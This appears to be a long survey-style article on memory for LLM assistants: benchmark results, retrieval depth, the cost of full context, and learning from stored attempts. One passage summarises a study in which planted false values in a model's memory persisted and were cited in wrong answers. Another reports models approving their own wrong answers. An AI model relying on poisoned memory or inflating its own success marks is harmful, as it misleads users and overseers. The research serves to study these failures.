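T-Mem scored 74.8% on the questions that LoCoMo-Plus adds to LoCoMo. HyperMem, the best of the other memory systems, scored 48.6%, and A-Mem scored 17.2%. Removing both kinds of scene trigger lowered T-Mem's score to 52.6% on these questions, but lowered its score on the original LoCoMo questions by only 0.4 points. A developer who tested only on LoCoMo could therefore conclude that the triggers were useless.

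Triggers for single facts, like those in the allergy example, showed no such benefit. Removing them lowered the LoCoMo-Plus score by 0.25 points, apparently one question out of 401. Guo and colleagues say the benchmark can't properly measure the value of these triggers, because the earlier information in its questions is a short dialogue rather than an isolated fact. Three of the researchers also helped create LoCoMo-Plus, so a test from another group would be more convincing. Triggers are also guesses about future needs, so the allergy triggers won't help in September if the model that writes them leaves out restaurants.

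Poor search is only part of why these questions are hard. With the entire conversation in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 21.1% on them and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.1%. Both are older models, but they had the necessary information and usually failed to use it.

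## How many memories should the model be given, and why not all of them?

Models are usually given ten memories, but that is often too few for a strong model. In most tests, strong models answer better with several thousand tokens of retrieved text than with ten short messages. But giving them the entire history costs much more, and on long histories it has led to worse answers than an ordinary search.

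The restaurant request shows what a larger k gains and loses. Suppose dense retrieval ranks the user's four messages in this order:

| k | Message added | Recall@k | What the model learns about her diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May: a restaurant for her mother's birthday | 0 | Nothing |
| 2 | March: vegetarian | 0.5 | An outdated fact |
| 3 | June: eats fish | 1 | What it needs |
| 4 | Last week: the printer | 1 | Nothing more |

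Giving the model a third item corrects the answer. The fourth only lengthens the prompt and adds a small risk that the model reads meaning into the word "Friday". The May message is a more dangerous distraction, because it is about the right subject but the wrong person. In a real store with thousands of items, a larger k brings in many more near misses like this. If the user asks about something she has never mentioned, everything the search returns is a distraction.

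### Ten of what?

The value of k says little without the length of the items. If the instructions and the question take $P$ tokens and the average item takes $\ell$, the prompt has about

$$T(k) = P + k\ell$$

tokens. Terranova and colleagues report average prompts of 385, 658 and 1,196 tokens for 5, 10 and 20 retrieved messages. Those figures fit $P \approx 114$ and $\ell \approx 54$, so each extra message adds about 54 tokens.

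Other researchers use ten as their default for very different items. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores "beliefs" about the user, each with a confidence weight, and retrieves ten of them along with the messages they came from. Ten is also the default in *According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests memory for about four years of one person's emails, photos and videos, and in *Mem-Gallery* (Bei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test built on conversations that include images.

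| Ten items of this kind | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| LoCoMo messages (Terranova and colleagues) | 650 |
| Emails (Mei and colleagues) | 1,000 |
| A-Mem notes (Terranova and colleagues) | 2,500 to 3,500 |
| Beliefs with their source messages (Zhong and colleagues) | 3,100 |
| Photos (Mei and colleagues) | 25,000 |
| Whole LongMemEval sessions | 30,000 |

The email figure leaves out the rest of the prompt, and the last two rows are estimates. A photo in that collection takes up about 2,500 tokens, and the longer LongMemEval histories have 1.5 million tokens in 500 sessions, or 3,000 per session.

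Even the number of items can be misleading. In Mnemis, which searches by both similarity and category, k = 10 means 50 items: 10 pieces of conversation, 20 entities (people, places and things) and 20 facts that connect them.

Systems that put more text into the prompt don't always score higher, either. Zhong and colleagues ran ten memory systems on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1. MemoryOS used the most text, at 5,200 tokens per question, and had the second-lowest score, 66.0%. MemOS scored 78.6% with 2,400 tokens. Scores also depend on what each system retrieves, so the useful experiments change k, the number of memories retrieved, and keep the system the same.

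### What happens as k rises

The results below are from LoCoMo, except Threader's, which are from LongMemEval. The first two rows give F1 and the others give the percentage of answers a judge accepted, so only the trend within each row is meaningful.

| System | What k counts | Answering model | Values of k | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval (Terranova and colleagues) | Single messages | Llama 3.2 3B | 5, 10, 20 | 11.2, 10.9, 10.9 |
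| A-Mem (*A-MEM*) | Messages with added keywords, tags and descriptions | GPT-4o-mini | 10 to 50 | Rise, then level off or dip |
| PreCoMem (Zhong and colleagues) | Beliefs | GPT-4.1 | 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 75.2, 82.3, 85.1, 84.3, 82.5 |
| Raw text only (Tang and colleagues) | Pieces of conversation | GPT-4.1-mini | 5, 10, 30, 50 | 64.3, 73.8, 82.7, 85.6 |
| Mnemis (Tang and colleagues) | Pieces of conversation, with twice as many entities and facts | GPT-4.1-mini | 5, 10, 30, 50 | 92.2, 93.3, 93.9, 93.4 |
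| Threader | Segments on one topic | GPT-5-mini | 5, 12 | 82.6, 90.6 |

The raw-text row shows the clearest benefit from a larger k. Accuracy rose by 21 points between 5 and 50 items and was still rising at 50. Mnemis's accuracy hardly changed over the same range because it already retrieved most of the necessary information at k = 5. This is partly because that setting gives the model 25 items, and partly because the category route and the reranker put the relevant ones at the top. A developer with a weak search can therefore partly compensate by retrieving more items.

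This works only if the missing information is in the store. Quadrupling the number of extracted items barely helped in An's experiment, because the extraction had already discarded the details needed to answer the questions.

The first row shows no gain, but the model was very weak. Judging by its scores, it was probably the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The table's figures are averages over the four types of answerable question. On the adversarial questions, the model correctly refused 4.5% of the time with five messages and 2.5% with 20. One would expect extra distractions to cause such a fall, but the model refused so rarely that this is weak evidence about when models refuse.

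*A-MEM* gives its results only as a graph and describes them in general terms. The developers then varied k by model and question type, choosing 40 or 50 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and mostly 10 for four small models. The lower values aren't evidence that small models need fewer memories, because the developers kept k at 10 wherever A-Mem was already beating the other systems, without trying larger values. They also appear to have chosen k using the same questions they reported scores on. Their settings depend on question type, but a real assistant doesn't receive questions labelled by type.

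The token counts in *A-MEM* are also hard to reconcile with those settings. The paper reports 2,520 tokens per question for GPT-4o-mini and 1,216 for GPT-4o, although both used 40 to 50 notes. Terranova and colleagues measured 3,514 tokens for only ten A-Mem notes with GPT-4o-mini.

### Why PreCoMem got worse above ten

PreCoMem is the only system in the table with a clear peak followed by a clear fall. But in this system, k affects both the prompt and which beliefs the system changes.

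When the user says "I eat fish now", PreCoMem retrieves the k most relevant beliefs and measures how far the message departs from them. It then multiplies the result by a reliability score,

$$\rho = 1 - H,$$

where $H$ is a measure of how evenly the search scores are spread over the k beliefs, from 0 to 1. If one belief has nearly all of the score, $\rho$ is close to 1. If they all score the same, $\rho$ is 0. The system weakens an old belief, such as "The user is vegetarian", only when the product is above 0.6. Zhong and colleagues argue that a larger k usually spreads the scores more evenly, which lowers $\rho$ and leaves more outdated beliefs in place.

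A larger k also causes more false alarms. The system looks for the strongest contradiction between the new message and any retrieved belief. If each irrelevant belief has a 2% chance of looking like a contradiction, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 10 beliefs ($1 - 0.98^{10}$) and 33% with 20.

Between k = 10 and k = 20, accuracy fell most on temporal questions, from 84.7% to 80.3%, which fits this explanation. So the peak doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has trouble reading 20 beliefs. To test whether it does, the researchers would have to build the store once with k = 10 and then vary only the number of beliefs in the answering prompt.

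### Long items, weak models and scattered evidence

Differences between models are clearer in LongMemEval, where Wu and colleagues gave three models the same search results. The table covers the longer histories, with the original text as the key.

| Items in the prompt | Share of evidence found | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 58.2% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 51.8% |
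| 10 rounds | 69.2% | 67.0% | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 sessions | 70.6% | 67.0% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| 10 sessions | 78.3% | 67.6% | 57.0% | 46.4% |

All three models did better with ten rounds than with five. With ten sessions instead of five, GPT-4o barely improved and both Llama models got worse, the smaller one by six points, even though the longer prompts contained more of the evidence.

The table also shows that shorter items can achieve the same score with fewer tokens. GPT-4o scored 67.0% with either ten rounds or five sessions. Bei and colleagues count about five rounds in a LongMemEval session, which makes a round roughly 600 tokens. Ten rounds would therefore take up about 6,000 tokens, and five sessions about 15,000.

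Wu and colleagues also compared how the models performed with different numbers of retrieved tokens. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse beyond 3,000 tokens, while GPT-4o was still improving beyond 20,000. The 3,000-token limit is only a rough guide, since Llama improved slightly when it was given ten rounds instead of five, which would have taken it from about 3,000 tokens to 6,000.

Some other results for ten sessions are strange. When the search used summaries as keys, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 55.4% with five sessions to 25.2% with ten, though the search had found more of the evidence. GPT-4o had no trouble reading ten sessions when the original text was the key, so a technical fault seems more likely than distraction to explain the drop.

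The right k also depends on the question. "What did Ana name her cat?" needs one message, but "Which countries has Ana visited?" may need six, and a search that returns five can't find them all. In the raw-text version of Tang and colleagues' system, retrieving 50 items instead of 5 raised accuracy by 32 points on multi-hop questions (from 49.6% to 81.6%), but by only 6.3 points on open-domain questions, which need inference or outside knowledge.

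The same difficulty appears in *According to Me*, where an ordinary question needs 1.6 items on average and a hard one needs 6.3. With ten items per question, the best plain retrieval system in the main comparison found 68.7% of the evidence for ordinary questions and had an answer score of 51.0. For hard questions, it found 38.1% of the evidence and had an answer score of 16.3.

Retrieving more would solve only part of that problem. When Mei and colleagues skipped the search and gave the models exactly the right items, GPT-5 scored 85.3 on ordinary questions and 74.7 on hard ones. Combining about six pieces of evidence is evidently difficult even when the prompt contains nothing irrelevant.

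### Putting in the whole history

Giving the model full context means setting k to the number of items in the store, so retrieval can't miss a relevant memory. In LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues measured how the irrelevant text affects answers by testing each model twice, first with only the sessions that held the evidence and then with the entire 115,000-token history. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 87.0% with the evidence alone and 60.6% with the full history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 71.0% to 45.4%.

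Part of the reason may be that models tend to make better use of text near the beginning and end of a long prompt than of text in between, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle".

Tang and colleagues compared full context with plain retrieval of ten pieces of raw conversation, using two somewhat newer models:

| | Full context | Ten pieces of raw text |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 72.3% | 68.2% |
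| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 80.6% | 73.8% |
| LongMemEval, shorter version, GPT-4o-mini | 55.0% | 67.2% |
| LongMemEval, shorter version, GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6% | 72.6% |

Comparisons that retrieve too little text can make full context look better than it is. On LoCoMo's short histories, full context scored higher than retrieval limited to ten pieces. But in the same paper, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.7% with 30 pieces and 85.6% with 50, both higher than with the full conversation. On LongMemEval's longer histories, full context appears to do worse than retrieval.

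Full context did worst on LongMemEval's preference questions. GPT-4o-mini got two of the 30 right with the whole history and 21 with retrieval, while GPT-4.1-mini got five with the whole history and 26 with retrieval. As in the restaurant request, the user doesn't name what the model should remember. With 115,000 tokens in the prompt, the models presumably gave generic suggestions. Retrieval puts a few relevant remarks next to the question, which may make the model more likely to use them.

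On questions about facts that had changed, however, GPT-4o-mini did better with full context (78.2% correct) than with retrieval (70.5%). A search can return the outdated fact without the new one, while the full history contains both.

Giving the model the full conversation can also make false memories more likely. Terranova and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini correctly declined to answer LoCoMo's adversarial questions 84.3% of the time with ten retrieved messages and 52.9% with the full conversation. Some of the refusals with retrieved messages are probably lucky, because the model also declines when the search finds nothing useful.

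The models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. Current models handle long prompts much better and would probably lose less accuracy. This would be easy to check by giving a current model each LongMemEval question with the evidence alone, with 50 retrieved rounds and with the full history. Even a model that lost no accuracy could not read a history longer than its context window, and processing the full history would still take more compute with every session.

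### What each method costs

Terranova and colleagues measured the length of the prompts that GPT-4o-mini received for each LoCoMo question. Full context took 23,132 tokens, plain retrieval of ten messages took 649, and A-Mem took 3,514. These figures exclude the work of building the store. Plain retrieval only needs an embedding for each message, which takes little compute. A-Mem also needs two model calls per message, or 1,176 calls for an average LoCoMo conversation of 588 turns.

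A-Mem can never become cheaper than plain retrieval, because it costs more both to build and to use. Only better answers could justify it. Compared with full context, it saves 19,618 tokens on each question, so it eventually makes up for the cost of building its store. If each call at write time uses 1,000 tokens, counting input and output at the same price, the number of questions needed is

$$\frac{1{,}176 \times 1{,}000}{23{,}132 - 3{,}514} \approx 60.$$

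With 2,000 tokens per call, it takes 120 questions to save as many tokens as building the store used. A longer history doesn't change this number much, since the tokens used to build the store and the tokens saved per question both grow with the number of messages.

Discounts on repeated input can change the result completely. Many providers charge less for text that matches the beginning of a recent prompt, because they can reuse the computation. Full context is well suited to this, since the history stays the same and only the question at the end changes. Retrieved items differ from one question to the next, so they rarely qualify. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per call and no discount for A-Mem:

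| Price of repeated input | Cost of full context per question, in full-price tokens | Questions before A-Mem is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 23,132 | 60 |
| Half price | 11,566 | 146 |
| One tenth | 2,313 | Never |

A-Mem no longer saves money once repeated input costs less than about 15% of the full price. Plain retrieval is the cheapest method in every row, and would be until that price fell below 3% of the full price. Providers usually keep the text ready for only a limited time, so a user who asks one question a month would pay full price for her history each time, while one who sends 50 messages in an afternoon would get most of the discount.

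For an assistant in daily use, the cost of each new round is a more useful measure. If A-Mem saves both the user's message and the reply, it makes four calls per round, using 4,000 tokens for writing and about 3,500 for reading, or about 7,500 in total. At full price, full context is cheaper only until the history reaches about 7,500 tokens.

Some stores take far more tokens to build. Mnemis used about 5.5 million input and output tokens for each LoCoMo conversation, while putting the full conversation into the prompt for all 154 of its scored questions would have taken about 3.6 million. Mnemis raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 80.6% to 93.3%, but it didn't save money. A developer who wants to cut costs would do better to start with plain retrieval and a larger k. By the formula above, 50 LoCoMo messages would take about 2,800 tokens, fewer than ten A-Mem notes take.

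### How to lay the memories out

The same memories can lead to better or worse answers depending on how the prompt presents them. Wu and colleagues tested two changes with only the evidence sessions in the prompt. The first was to put each item in JSON, a format that labels every piece of information. The June message might become:

`{"date": "June", "speaker": "user", "text": "I eat fish now."}`

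The second was to have the model take notes before answering, a method called Chain-of-Note. The model writes down what is relevant in each item, then reasons from its notes. For the restaurant request, it might note "March: vegetarian", "June: now eats fish" and "May: about her mother, not her".

For GPT-4o, the best combination scored up to ten points higher than the others, even though the model had all the evidence in every case. JSON helped consistently only when the model also took notes. Wu and colleagues always sorted the items by date and don't report testing any other order. Date order is still a sensible default, because it shows which statement about the user's diet is newer.

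Notes work much less well when the prompt is full of irrelevant text. The paper's early tests show accuracy without and with notes:

| Model | Evidence only | Entire history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% → 92.4% | 60.6% → 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% → 84.8% | 33.4% → 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% → 71.0% | 45.4% → 42.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 70.2% → 72.2% | 38.0% → 34.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 66.0% → 65.2% | 34.2% → 32.4% |

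When the prompt contained the entire history, taking notes helped only GPT-4o. The weaker models may have lost track of the question while taking notes on some 50 sessions, most of them irrelevant. Many current models already work through a problem in writing before they answer, so an instruction to take notes may now help less than it did in 2024.

Mei and colleagues found an even larger effect from labelled fields. They wrote each memory either in ordinary sentences or as a list of fields such as time, location and people, and they say both versions contain the same information. When Qwen3-VL-8B received exactly the right memories, the fields raised its score from 70.0 to 77.8 on ordinary questions and from 25.6 to 47.3 on hard ones. Labels probably make it easier to compare dates and places across memories. They add little overhead compared with a more elaborate store, though they take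 up some tokens.

### Letting k vary

Some questions need one memory and others need six, so a fixed k will be wrong for some of them. An alternative is to retrieve every memory above a similarity threshold. In the earlier example, the March, June and printer messages had similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to the restaurant question. A threshold of 0.4 would keep both statements about diet and drop the printer message. It could also return nothing when the question is about a topic the user has never mentioned, which a fixed k can't do. But similarity scores vary with the embedding model and the wording of the question, so a threshold that works for one question may be too strict for another.

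A token budget makes the size of the prompt more predictable when items vary in length. The program adds items in order of rank until it has used, say, 4,000 tokens, which could be many short messages or a few long ones. It still gives every question the same amount of text, whether or not the question needs that much.

Retrieving a long list and keeping only the best items can help if the reranker is good enough. Mei and colleagues retrieved 20 items and had a reranker choose ten. A reranker with 4 billion parameters raised the score from 53.2 to 55.8, but one with 0.6 billion lowered it to 52.0 because it dropped some of the evidence that the first search had ranked in the top ten.

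EnSIMem varies the number of retrieved episodes from question to question, but this performed only barely better than a fixed limit of eight. Models that can search repeatedly, as in SUMER and Chronos, can also vary how much they read, but this requires extra model calls.

### Why search logs can't show which memories helped

The logs of an ordinary top-k search don't contain enough information for a developer to improve the choice of memories by keeping the items that often appear in prompts with good answers and deleting the rest.

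Suppose the program always retrieves the March and June messages together when the user asks about restaurants, and 90% of the answers are good. Let $f(S)$ be the share of good answers when the prompt contains the set of memories $S$. The value of the June message is the difference it makes:

$$v(\text{June}) = f(\{\text{March, June}\}) - f(\{\text{March}\})$$

The log gives the first term, 0.9, but not the second, because the program never left the June message out. If the model would have done just as well without the message, $f(\{\text{March}\})$ is 0.9 and the message is worth nothing. If every answer would have been bad without it, $f(\{\text{March}\})$ is 0 and the message is worth 0.9. The log would be the same in both cases, however many questions it covered. It also can't show whether a memory that always ranks just below the cut-off would have helped, because the model never used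 that memory to answer a question.

Comparing answers to different questions doesn't solve the problem. The June message may be missing from prompts about the printer, but those answers are good or bad for reasons unrelated to its absence.

The program has to vary the memories for the same kind of question. It could leave the June message out of some prompts at random and compare the results, but detecting a fall from 90% to 80% reliably would take roughly 200 answers with the message and 200 without, which is more restaurant requests than any one user makes. Some of her real requests would also get worse answers. It is more practical to rerun old questions offline, with and without each memory, and have a judge compare the answers. That takes at least one extra model call for every memory tested, so a developer would probably test only the memories that appear in prompts most often.

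## What does an episodic store help a model do?

The event records in an episodic store fairly reliably help a model answer questions about the past. Attempt records can help the model do better on tasks like ones it has tried before, but they can also make it worse if nothing reliable marks those attempts as right or wrong.

### Questions about the past

By the end of September, the user's semantic store contains two facts: she eats fish but no meat, and she is planning a trip to Lisbon. The first is enough to choose a restaurant, but neither helps much with the following questions:

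| Question | Answer from the event record |
|---|---|
| When did I start eating fish? | Some time between March and June. She first mentioned it in June. |
| Was I vegetarian when I was planning the Lisbon trip? | Yes. She said both in the same message in March. |
| What did you suggest last time I asked for a restaurant? | A vegetarian one, and she objected. |
| Why do you think I don't eat meat? | She said she was vegetarian in March and has since added only fish. |

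The last answer shows that "no meat" is an inference, since the user never said it. With the two messages in its context, the model can explain its reasoning, and she can correct the inference if she has gone back to eating meat as well.

### Agent Zero Memory's timeline

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system from the company Zero Labs built to answer such questions. A model turns chats and files into a timeline of events, each with a short description and a time. When a fact changes, the system adds a new event and leaves the old one in place. Every item carries its origin, its creation time and a pointer to the source turn or file. The system also keeps a graph of people and projects and a curated set of lasting facts. It searches all three stores at once and merges the answers.

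Under a rule called the citation lock, the model may cite only items it has opened, and at least one cited item must support each claim in its answer. If it can't meet both conditions, it must decline to answer. The software enforces the first condition by blocking citations to unopened items, but the second depends on the model reading the items correctly. It could open the March message, cite it and wrongly conclude that the user doesn't eat fish. Zhu and Wu's claim that the lock "structurally excluded" fabrication is therefore too strong.

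The pointers matter because stored notes can be wrong. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted false values in a model's memory of a dialogue. 80% of these values remained at the end of the dialogue, and the model cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. Such an answer would look well supported to a user who saw only the cited note, but a link to the original message would let them see the mistake.

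Agent Zero Memory scored 95.6% on LongMemEval with GPT-5.5 and 93.57% on LoCoMo with Claude Sonnet 5. The LoCoMo score represents 1,441 correct answers, which happens to be the number of questions with sound references in Penfield Labs' audit. Each score comes from a single run with the best of several models. Zhu and Wu didn't test the system without its timeline, so the results don't show how much the timeline contributes.

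One paper argues that the memory matters more than the model, because eight models scored within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval. But its LoCoMo tests also included GPT-5.4-mini, which scored only 81.1%.

The Chronos test described earlier gives better evidence about timelines. Removing the dated events hurt GPT-4o's performance far more than Claude Opus 4.6's, so a separate timeline may matter most for weaker models.

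Event records can also cover what the model itself did. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EMemBench*, had models play games and then answer questions about their own play, such as which action came four steps before the player first slept. A program computed the correct answers from the game's logs. The table gives accuracy over 15 text games:

| Memory | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
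| History in the prompt | 49.7% | 40.8% | 44.9% |
| A-Mem | 49.9% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| Mem0 | 36.3% | 35.2% | 41.4% |

A-Mem helped the two smaller models but not GPT-5.1. Mem0 did especially badly on GPT-5.1's multi-hop questions, scoring 8.7%, compared with 35.7% when the history was in the prompt. Extracted facts probably lose the order of actions, which many of these questions depend on. However, each system played its own games, so the histories were not identical.

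### Learning from an attempt

An attempt record is part of a cycle of attempt, outcome, reflection, storage and retrieval. The September restaurant request left a record of the vegetarian suggestion, the user's objection and the model's reflection that it missed the June message. In November, the user asks where to have lunch near her office. A search retrieves the September record because the tasks are similar, and the model checks for her latest statement about food before it answers.

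*Reflexion* (2023) used this cycle to retry the same task, raising GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 80% to 91%. *ExpeL*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), carried experience over to new tasks. Its agent practised on training tasks, compared its failures with its successes and kept a list of general insights. For each new task, the agent received those insights and its successful attempts at the most similar training tasks. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this raised the success rate from 40% to 59%.

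Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested both methods on three recent open models. Each agent practised for ten rounds and then faced new tasks in ALFWorld, an online shop and a science game. These are average success rates over the three:

| What the agent uses | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
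| Reflexion | 38.3% | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| ExpeL | 16.7% | 56.0% | 62.2% |
| Past attempts and outcomes | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Stored lessons only | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Past attempts and stored lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Past attempts, with temporary lessons | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

Learning from attempts still helps newer models, but ExpeL lowered Llama 4 Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%. For all three models, raw attempts also worked better on average than stored lessons, much as raw conversation usually works better than extracted facts.

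The last row is the researchers' method, Anti-Persistence, which keeps only the attempts and their outcomes. When a new task arrives, the model can write guidance from the most relevant attempts, use it once and discard it. In a separate test that changed only whether the agent kept this guidance, discarding it raised scores by 3 to 28 points in all four settings. A lesson that suits one task may be wrong for the next, and writing new guidance each time lets the model take the current task into account.

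### COUNTERMEM checks what would have worked

A failed attempt shows that one action was wrong, but not which action would have been right. The September reflection implies that a fish restaurant would have pleased the user, but nobody tested that. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tries to fill this gap by testing alternatives before storing them.

In their example, a user asks a database for people aged at least 18, and the model writes the condition `age > 18`, which leaves out anyone who is exactly 18. The system proposes up to four small edits, including `age >= 18`. It runs each edit from a copy of the original state and calculates the improvement:

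$$\Delta(a') = U(H(s, a')) - U(H(s, a))$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the failed action, $a'$ the edited one, $H$ the program that checks the result, and $U$ a score from 0 to 1. The system considers storing an edit only if $\Delta$ is above 0.05. The record holds the situation, both actions, the results of the checks and the condition under which the correction applies, such as "the request says *at least*". On a later task, a small trained network selects one of up to three matching records to show the model, or selects none.

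With the open model gpt-oss-120b, checking alternatives and storing the corrections for later tasks raised the average score on mathematics, coding, database queries and logic problems from 39.0 to 57.5. Storing corrections without checking them raised it by only 5.2 points, and checking alternatives without storing them raised it by 7.1, so most of the gain needed both steps.

It also helps to store the condition under which a correction applies. Pu and colleagues built look-alike tasks in which the old correction would be wrong, such as a request for people *strictly above* 18. Memory made the result worse in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when they removed the condition from the records.

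The results may be noisy, because generating several candidate answers without any memory unexpectedly lowered the coding score from 48.7 to 38.1. The database tasks also compare results with an answer key during testing, and no real user could supply one.

COUNTERMEM needs an automatic checker and a state it can copy or reset, which programming tasks often have but conversations lack. For example, an assistant can't rerun a conversation from September, suggest a fish restaurant and see whether the user likes it.

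### Who marks the answer?

The restaurant record is useful because the user objected. Had she said nothing, there would have been no way to tell whether she was happy with the suggestion or had looked elsewhere. When users give no feedback, systems often rely on the model's own evaluation of its response.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often models approve their own wrong answers to factual questions. The rate was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini.

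A simple calculation shows what this does to a store. Let $e$ be the share of tasks the agent gets wrong, $\ell$ the share of wrong answers it approves and $s$ the share of right answers it approves. The share of approved memories that are wrong is

$$p = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$$

With $e = 0.4$, $\ell = 0.54$ and $s = 0.9$, this is about 29%. But wrong memories also cause new errors. On a test of writing database queries, the agent's error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of its trusted memories that were wrong. If the same effect held here, $p$ would level off at about 44%, and the agent would get about 57% of tasks wrong instead of 40%.

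Before any correction, the stored marks for Haiku's answers had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. Having GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, mark the answers again raised the correlation only to 0.32, partly because GPT-5.4 tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

Self-marked memory can still be better than none. On the database test, accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-marked memory and 56.9% after the researchers corrected inflated marks without using an answer key.

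### Which attempts to keep

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for storing agents' attempts at tasks. The three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, queried hospital records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks.

| Attempts added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a fixed set of examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
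| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every attempt performed worse than agents that added nothing new to their memory. The agents tended to copy what they retrieved, and the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. Copying helps when the stored attempt was right, but it spreads the error to new tasks when the attempt was wrong.

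To isolate this effect in the driving task, the researchers retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or only what a language model approved. This is good evidence that errors build up in a store.

A system can also delete bad records after storing them. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had been retrieved several times and were mostly followed by poor results. Accuracy on hospital records rose from 38.9% to 42.7% when the answer key was used to judge results, but accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

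*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule, counting task successes in a lesson's favor and failures against it. These counts have the same weakness as ordinary search logs, because a useful lesson that comes up mainly on hard tasks will look harmful.

### How a wrong lesson survives

Even when an attempt is correctly marked as a success or failure, the agent can draw the wrong lesson from it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a changed booking with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again, so the stored lesson still recommends the forbidden payment.

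Bad luck can also produce wrong lessons. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 11 current models and 256 invented tasks, each with a choice between a more and a less reliable tool. In the key condition, an earlier run had used the better tool, which failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. That session could see the full log of hundreds of past runs, which showed which tool was better.

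With the lesson in their prompt, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note in its place. The lesson clearly misled six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but had a much smaller effect or none on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three others.

The rate fell to 7.5% when the prompt for writing lessons told the model to judge the decision by what was known at the time. It fell to 3.1% with a prompt that was worded the same way after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change.

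Nakayashiki tested only one reuse of each lesson, but Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, followed GPT-5-mini through hundreds of web tasks and saw a poor strategy reinforce itself. When a map website failed to load a route, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the earth's surface and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method as a success. The earlier in a run it saved the method, the more often it retrieved and used the formula later.

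In Nakayashiki's experiment, by contrast, a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on the next choice. Those models had a long log to check the lesson against, and the map agent had nothing similar. A record of how often a method has worked may therefore protect better against lucky successes than against unlucky failures.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same kind of inheritance in stored lessons. In most of the settings they examined, lessons were more often harmful if they came from attempts guided by a harmful lesson. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks could explain why both the earlier and later lessons were harmful.

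Ye and colleagues also found that the order of tasks matters. They tested ReasoningBank, a method that stores lessons from successes and failures, and gave it the correct outcome of every attempt. On the WebArena benchmark, it raised success from 54.8% to 56.3% with the tasks in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, but that gain is small enough to be chance. In one shuffled order, success fell to 49.8%. It rose to 52.7% when the model that wrote the lessons was given more information, such as the marking criteria, error messages and a list of actions the agent couldn't take, but this was still below the 54.8% achieved without memory.

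## What does a semantic store help a model do, and how is it kept up to date?

A semantic store lets a model tailor its answers to a user without first finding the relevant past conversation. The hard part is keeping the stored facts current. Some systems miss changes in the user's life, and others record them but lose what was true before.

### A profile in every prompt

The simplest way to use stored facts is to put a short profile of the user into every prompt. For the user who started eating fish, it might read "Eats fish but no meat. Planning a trip to Lisbon." When she asks for a restaurant, her diet is already in the prompt, so it doesn't matter that her question shares no useful word with "I eat fish now". The profile also helps with requests nobody foresaw, such as which meal to order on a flight. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes the main role of stored knowledge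 as "stable grounding and constraint", and a diet is one such constraint.

A short profile also uses few tokens. Fifty facts of 12 tokens each take 600, about as many as ten retrieved LoCoMo messages. Because the profile seldom changes, a developer can put it near the start of the prompt, where it may qualify for the discount on repeated input.

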